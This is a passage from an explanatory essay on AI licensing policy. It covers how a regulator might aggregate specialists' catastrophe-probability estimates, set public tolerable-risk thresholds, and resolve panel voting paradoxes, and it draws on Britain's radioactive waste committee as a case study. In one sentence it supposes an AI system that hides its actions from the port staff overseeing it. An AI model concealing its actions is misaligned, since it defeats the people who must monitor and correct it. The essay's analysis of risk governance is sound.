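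The method works only if people who do well on the seed questions also do well on the real one. For an AI catastrophe, nobody can write good seed questions. Suppose the regulator had results from 15 earlier systems just like the one seeking a licence, and none had caused a catastrophe. A specialist who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% for each system would have given that outcome a 98.5% probability, and one who put it at 2% would have given it 74%. Even this implausibly good evidence would favour the first specialist by only 1.3 to 1.

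Questions about next year's AI test scores would be easier to write, but they test a different skill from judging how likely a harm is. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on near-term questions, so weights based on that accuracy would hardly have favoured the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%, or the reverse. The question format would also be wrong, because the Classical Model is mainly for quantities such as costs or numbers of infections. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but it has been little used and needs many more seed questions.

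*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes *reciprocal scoring* as a substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes. Organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median estimate. Teams learn within days how well they did, even when the question concerns the next century. The paper calls this a "silver-standard" measure and advises treating it warily. Using these scores to set weights would be risky, because two teams with the same mistaken assumption could predict each other perfectly. A forecaster with unusual evidence might also score better by reporting what the other team probably thinks than by using that evidence.

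### Equal weights, trimming and separate figures

When forecasters have no relevant track record, equal weights are a reasonable default, but the regulator still has to decide whether to weight people or groups equally. Suppose 90 superforecasters all say 0.38% and 30 AI specialists all say 3%. The average is 1.0% if each person gets equal weight and 1.7% if each group does. The median of all 120 people is 0.38%, but recruiting another 70 specialists who also say 3% would raise it to 3%. The regulator should choose the groups and their weights before seeing any answers.

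Trimming is a compromise between the average and the median. The regulator discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. Dropping the highest and lowest of the five specialists' estimates above gives 0.57%, whether or not the specialists who gave those two estimates exaggerated.

Whether to discard an extreme estimate depends on how it was made. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* discuss a case in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which is far too high, and trimming the extreme answers fixes it. But the question could instead be whether someone will catch a virus with a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people guess from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds that it belongs to the virus that causes COVID-19.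 The ten estimates could be the same as in the lottery case, but trimming would now remove the only informed one.

When estimates differ as much as those of AI specialists and superforecasters, the regulator will often do better not to pool them. The specialists' median is 3% and the superforecasters' is 0.38%, which average to about 1.7%. If the country would accept only a 1% chance, the two medians fall on opposite sides of the limit, and the average would hide that.

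Some purposes, such as setting the size of a compensation fund, require a single number. For these, the regulator could take the median within each group, average the groups' medians, and publish every individual estimate so that others can try a different rule. The same publication should list residents' estimates under their own heading and state the answer format. A reader who sees that residents answered 2% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 30 million when asked for odds is unlikely to mistake either figure for a measurement of the risk.

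## Combining expert estimates with public values in a decision

The simplest way for a regulator to combine specialists' estimates with a rough measure of what residents would accept is a threshold rule. The regulator refuses the licence if the specialists' estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is higher than the public's *tolerable risk level*, the highest probability of a stated harm that people would accept for a stated benefit.

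### When the experts' dispute matters

The specialists in the licensing case put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at between 0.1% and 2%. If the public would tolerate only 0.01%, even the lowest estimate is ten times the limit, and the regulator should refuse the license without resolving the specialists' disagreement. The 0.5% limit considered earlier falls within the range of estimates, so better evidence could change the decision.

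The regulator can roughly estimate the value of that evidence. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people, and residents' concern is proportional to the number of deaths. If they would accept at most a 0.5% chance of the catastrophe in return for the system's benefits, they value those benefits as much as preventing 50 deaths.

| In lives | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 2% |
|---|---|---|
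| Value of the benefits | 50 | 50 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 200 |
| Net result of granting the licence | +40 | −150 |

If the two estimates are equally likely to be right, granting the licence now would lose 55 lives on average, so the regulator would refuse. A trial that revealed the true figure would let it grant the licence in the half of cases where doing so gains 40 lives, so the trial is worth up to 20 lives. If residents would tolerate only 0.01%, the benefits would be worth one life and the regulator would refuse whatever the trial found, so the trial would be worth nothing.

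Real trials are seldom so decisive. To justify granting the licence, the results would have to favour the 0.1% estimate over the 2% estimate by nearly 4 to 1. Even the 15 catastrophe-free systems imagined earlier would favour the 0.1% estimate by only 1.3 to 1. The regulator would do better to test a specific assumption that the specialists disagree about, such as whether port staff would notice a system that had begun to hide its actions.

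The threshold rule helps less when specialists disagree more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two computer scientists, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Their estimates are for AI in general, not one licence. But if the regulator's advisers disagreed that much, almost any tolerable level of risk would fall between their estimates.

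### When the public's level is unstable

People's answers about tolerable risk depend on the wording, so the regulator may get a different level each time it asks. This matters only if it could change the decision. If residents' answers suggest 0.001% in one format and 0.05% in another, they differ by a factor of 50, but the regulator should refuse in both cases because both levels are below every specialist's estimate. If the answers suggest 0.05% and 1%, the regulator should refuse at 0.05%, but at 1% the decision depends on which specialists are right.

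In that position, the regulator should first try to clarify what level of risk the public accepts. Asking residents again after a deliberative poll is probably quicker than running a trial, and if their answers settle at 0.05%, the regulator can skip the trial.

The decision may not need a precise level of risk. In the deliberative poll imagined earlier, only 45% of residents accepted a risk of 10 in 10,000 by the end. That is the most optimistic specialist's estimate, so most residents would refuse whichever specialist is right. However, only 200 residents considered that risk, so true support could be as high as 52%.

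If residents' answers never settle, the regulator needs a default. It could refuse the licence unless the risk is below all the residents' answers, which puts the burden of doubt on the company and on patients waiting for medicines. Or it could grant the licence unless the risk is above all of them, which puts that burden on everyone exposed. The regulator can ask residents which default they prefer, because the choice depends on which mistake is worse.

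### Who sets the level for frontier AI

Companies and governments mostly use a different kind of threshold for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability levels that trigger stronger precautions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

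A model's capabilities and training compute are easier to measure than its chance of causing a catastrophe, but whoever sets a threshold for them is still deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose specialists think a model just below a company's capability threshold has a 0.05% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company releases such models with ordinary precautions, it is treating that risk as tolerable, perhaps without ever writing the number down.

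Recent proposals differ on who should set the limits on acceptable AI risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that companies' own safety frameworks could lead to an industry consensus, with outside auditors helping to make the frameworks consistent. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* objects to leaving this to industry alone, and cites a 2024 survey in which 51–78% of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. "Third parties" could mean a regulator, an auditor or a citizens' assembly, and these are not equally suitable. An auditor can check whether a company keeps to its limit, but has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

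*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats tying acceptable risk to actual harms as an unsolved problem, and lists affected members of the public among the people who should work on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers on how they set their risk tolerance. Half of that grade depends on whether they consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators, and the other half on whether they justified departures from other industries' norms. One developer scored 0% on both. The first criterion is fairly lenient, since a company could meet it by consulting only a regulator.

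A better arrangement would be for a regulator to consult residents and then set the tolerable level of risk. Developers and auditors would then work out which capabilities would push a system over that level.

### A majority for each reason but not for the result

The threshold rule splits the licensing decision into a question about probability and a question about acceptable risk. A panel that votes on both questions and on the licence can contradict itself even when each member is consistent. Suppose a three-person panel agrees to grant the licence only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.5% and the benefits would justify a 0.5% chance.

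| | Is the chance below 0.5%? | Would the benefits justify 0.5%? | Grant the licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel grants the licence if it votes on the two premises and follows the result, but refuses it by two to one if it votes directly on the conclusion. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Most judges may find that a valid contract existed, and most may find that the defendant's behaviour would breach such a contract, yet only a minority finds the defendant liable. With three premises, a majority can accept each premise even though every member rejects the conclusion.

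List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always produce complete and logically consistent answers if it must accept any combination of consistent individual opinions, treat all members equally and treat all questions the same way.

A panel therefore has to accept one of three compromises. It can let the chair decide when the answers conflict, which gives the chair more power than the other members. It can derive the conclusion from its votes on the premises, which treats some questions as more basic. Or it can require a larger majority. With three questions, consistency requires more than two-thirds support, so a panel of three must be unanimous. The panel above would then decide nothing, and a company that needs a licence to operate would have to treat that as a refusal.

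Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004) argue in *Democracy and Argument* that voting on premises is clearly better for reaching the right answer for the right reasons. If the reasons don't matter, voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable. To see why, suppose both premises are factual, such as that a safety test is sound and that staff could run the freight system by hand. The panel should grant the licence only if both are true, and each of three members independently has a 60% chance of judging each premise correctly.

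| What is true | Right decision | Chance of it when voting on premises | Chance of it when voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises | Grant | 42% | 30% |
| One premise | Refuse | 77% | 85% |
| Neither premise | Refuse | 88% | 93% |

Voting on the conclusion leads to more refusals, because each member must accept both premises before voting yes. It therefore stops more bad licences but blocks more good ones. It also makes a refusal hard to explain. In the first example, the panel couldn't tell the company what to fix because, for each condition, most members thought the system met it.

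### Analysis, discussion and weights

Both ways of voting assume that somebody has already chosen the right questions. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, recommends involving the people a decision affects much earlier, through an *analytic-deliberative process*. *Analysis* means answering factual questions with rigorous methods that other specialists can repeat. In *deliberation*, people discuss an issue, consider the evidence and try to persuade one another. The council wanted agencies to assume that deliberation had a place at every step, instead of inviting comments only after they had done most of the work.

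Studies of a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada concentrated on health and neglected both the effect on the local economy and many Nevadans' feeling that it was unfair to choose a state with no nuclear power plants. At the Hanford nuclear weapons site in Washington state, by contrast, a broad working group called for different analyses of land that people might later farm.

The council acknowledged that there was little systematic knowledge of what worked, and the National Academies add that many of the report's examples had not been carefully evaluated. The council also warned that people who benefit from delay could demand more analysis and discussion to prolong it.

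*Multi-criteria decision analysis* combines specialists' knowledge and people's values more formally. Specialists score each option on several criteria, participants decide how much weight each criterion should get, and a computer adds up the weighted scores. If *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* is the option's score on it, then:

total = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ*

The weight on each criterion should reflect how much the options differ on it as well as how much people care about it. Cost may matter a great deal to someone buying a car, but it shouldn't affect the choice if all the cars cost the same. Participants can account for both through *swing weighting*, in which they ask how big the difference is between the top and bottom of each criterion's scale and how much that difference matters.

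A weighted total lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another. In the licensing case, cheap freight could make up for a risk of catastrophe that residents had said was too high. The regulator should therefore first exclude any option whose risk is above the tolerable level, then use weights only to compare the rest, such as a licence for medical research alone and one that also covers freight but keeps human dispatchers.

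### Britain's radioactive waste committee

Britain's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) used this method for an invisible hazard that may last hundreds of thousands of years. Earlier plans had failed partly because of inadequate public involvement, according to *Concepts That Could Aid a Site Selection Process* (Atherton, Hooper and Mathieson, 2004). In 2003 the government asked the new committee for a solution that would protect people and inspire public confidence.

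CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how the committee developed 27 detailed criteria under 11 headings, using suggestions from the public and interested organisations, and recruited specialists to score 14 options. Four citizens' panels, pupils from 15 schools, groups of stakeholders and several thousand people using a discussion guide gave their views on which criteria mattered most. But the committee's members set the final weights themselves, in public. They ranked the environment sixth, although participants in one public exercise had ranked it first. Swing weighting may explain part of the difference, though it also gave members a good deal of discretion.

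| Criterion | Committee's weight | Weight in the hardest test |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety in the first 300 years | 23.3% | 15.6% |
| Security against theft and attack | 23.3% | 15.6% |
| Burden on future generations | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| Flexibility | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| Worker safety | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| Environment | 7.1% | 15.6% |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Local amenity, such as noise and traffic | 1.7% | 10.7% |
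| Jobs and the local economy | 0.9% | 0.6% |

For high-level waste, the most radioactive kind, every form of geological disposal (burying the waste deep underground) scored higher than every form of long-term storage. The committee then tried other reasonable scores and weights. The result did not change when the committee halved the weight on future generations' burden, or when it combined the highest cost estimates for disposal with the lowest for storage.

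The hardest test used weights and scores chosen to reflect the most critical views of environmental groups and other non-governmental organisations. Disposal still came first, but underground storage near the waste's existing sites came extremely close. Storage would have overtaken disposal if flexibility had carried about 35% of the total weight instead of 16%. For uranium, small changes in the weights were enough to favour storage. For most of the waste, though, people could disagree a good deal about values and still reach the same recommendation, just as specialists can disagree about the size of a risk and still agree that it exceeds the tolerable level.

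However, the calculation left out safety after the first 300 years, which is the most distant part of the risk and the hardest to observe. Stores need guards and repairs, and the committee doubted that anyone could guarantee these for longer, so it compared all the options over 300 years and considered the long-term safety of disposal separately.

Members also compared the options as a whole, without scores, and most again preferred disposal for the most hazardous waste. They recommended geological disposal at a site where the local community was willing to take part, with secure storage in the meantime.

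The sharpest criticism came while the waste committee was still at work. In *Radioactive Waste Management* (2004), the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee judged the waste committee's membership unsuited to giving technical advice and complained that it spent too much effort on consultation methods. According to Hansard (2005), Parliament's official record, the Lords committee's chairman, Lord Oxburgh, asked a minister whether he would fly in an aircraft if a committee "representative of a broad spectrum of opinion" had chosen the engine design.

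Lord Oxburgh's comparison is fair for scoring, which requires engineers, and CoRWM brought in specialists for that a year later. It doesn't apply to weighting, because nobody learns from an engineering degree how to balance the safety of today's workers against a burden on their descendants.

In *The Importance of Nuclear Waste as an Issue for E&E*, two former members, Baverstock and Ball (2008), accuse the committee of groupthink and hostility to expertise. They left in spring 2005, before the specialists scored the options, so their account is better evidence about how the committee started than about its final scores.

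A more specific weakness was that CoRWM described uncertainty mostly in words. Dietz and Morton (2009), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, argue that it should have used probabilities. Without them, the size of the research programme the committee wanted on long-term safety remained unclear, and the government did not commit new money. Morton had worked as a consultant on CoRWM's scoring and weighting, which makes the criticism more credible.

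Many earlier critics liked the final recommendations. Dietz and Morton report that the Royal Society and the Lords committee responded well to them, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the government largely accepted them. Progress was then slow, and UK Parliament's *More urgency required in radioactive waste management, Lords say* (2010) describes the Lords' concern that neither the government nor CoRWM was conveying any sense of urgency.

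### Four ways to avoid full deference

CoRWM listened to specialists and the public but took responsibility for its own recommendations. A regulator in the licensing case would have to do the same, and could use four arrangements to avoid simply following either group.

The regulator could keep expert estimates and public values separate. In 1998 a Canadian review of nuclear waste disposal concluded that specialists had, on balance, adequately demonstrated the technical concept, but that nobody had shown it to have broad public support. A single combined score would have hidden the difference between those two findings. But specialists who know the most risk the public will accept may adjust their estimates to fall on one side of that limit, so the regulator should collect the estimates before publishing it.

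Separate inputs can also produce a decision that nobody wants. Suppose specialists think the chance of a catastrophe is below 0.5%, but that the benefits don't justify even that risk. Residents think the benefits would justify a risk that low, but believe the real chance is much higher. Both groups oppose the licence, but if specialists decide how likely a catastrophe is and residents decide how much risk is acceptable, the regulator grants it. Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, show that giving groups the right to decide different questions can conflict with respecting their unanimous opinions.

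Granting the licence might still be right, because the residents' objection depends on an estimate that the specialists reject. But the regulator should first show residents the specialists' estimate and ask again. If they still object, they may have a reason to distrust that estimate, and the regulator ought to hear their reason.

A regulator with a duty to give reasons could depart from either group's view if it stated in writing which claim it rejected and why. It might reject a specialist's estimate because the specialist overlooked evidence or answered a different question. It might reject the residents' verdict because most of them relied on a false belief, or because following it would violate someone's rights. It should not reject either view just because it is inconvenient.

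CoRWM did something like this with phased disposal, which leaves an underground site open for a long time so that people can still retrieve the waste. Most participants in the citizens' panels and the schools project supported it. Some committee members replied that nobody was likely to retrieve the waste, and that keeping the site open would burden later generations. The committee published both arguments and left the choice for later discussion, including with communities that might host a site.

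A duty to give reasons for overriding residents' views can fail because officials can nearly always find some fact that residents misunderstood. The regulator should have to show that the mistake affected those views, by correcting it and asking residents again.

Another option is to let either group delay the decision once, for example by six months, while someone investigates a specific question. If a good system's benefits arrive evenly over ten years, that delay loses a twentieth of them, a small loss in return for evidence that could settle the case. Ten such delays would lose half. Some people may want delay for its own sake. Baverstock and Ball say that some opponents of nuclear power welcomed the lack of a solution for its waste, because it was their strongest argument against new reactors. An AI company's competitors could use delays in the same way.

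Local consent is a stronger protection than delay, but it suits waste sites better than AI. In 2000 the council of Eurajoki in Finland agreed to host a repository for spent nuclear fuel. If it had refused, the government could have looked for another town. A town that refused the AI licence would not protect its residents from a catastrophe that began elsewhere in the country.

The regulator could also make the licence expire after two years and use new estimates and a new survey of residents to decide whether to renew it. This helps when forecasts and opinions go out of date, but two years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of safety, because even a system with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over ten years would almost certainly not cause one in the first two. The review would have to rely on test results and near misses instead.

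A more serious problem is that freight companies may have dismissed their dispatchers before the review, so withdrawing the licence could itself cause food shortages. The regulator could reduce that danger by requiring companies to keep enough dispatchers to run freight without the system, and to practise doing so one day a month.
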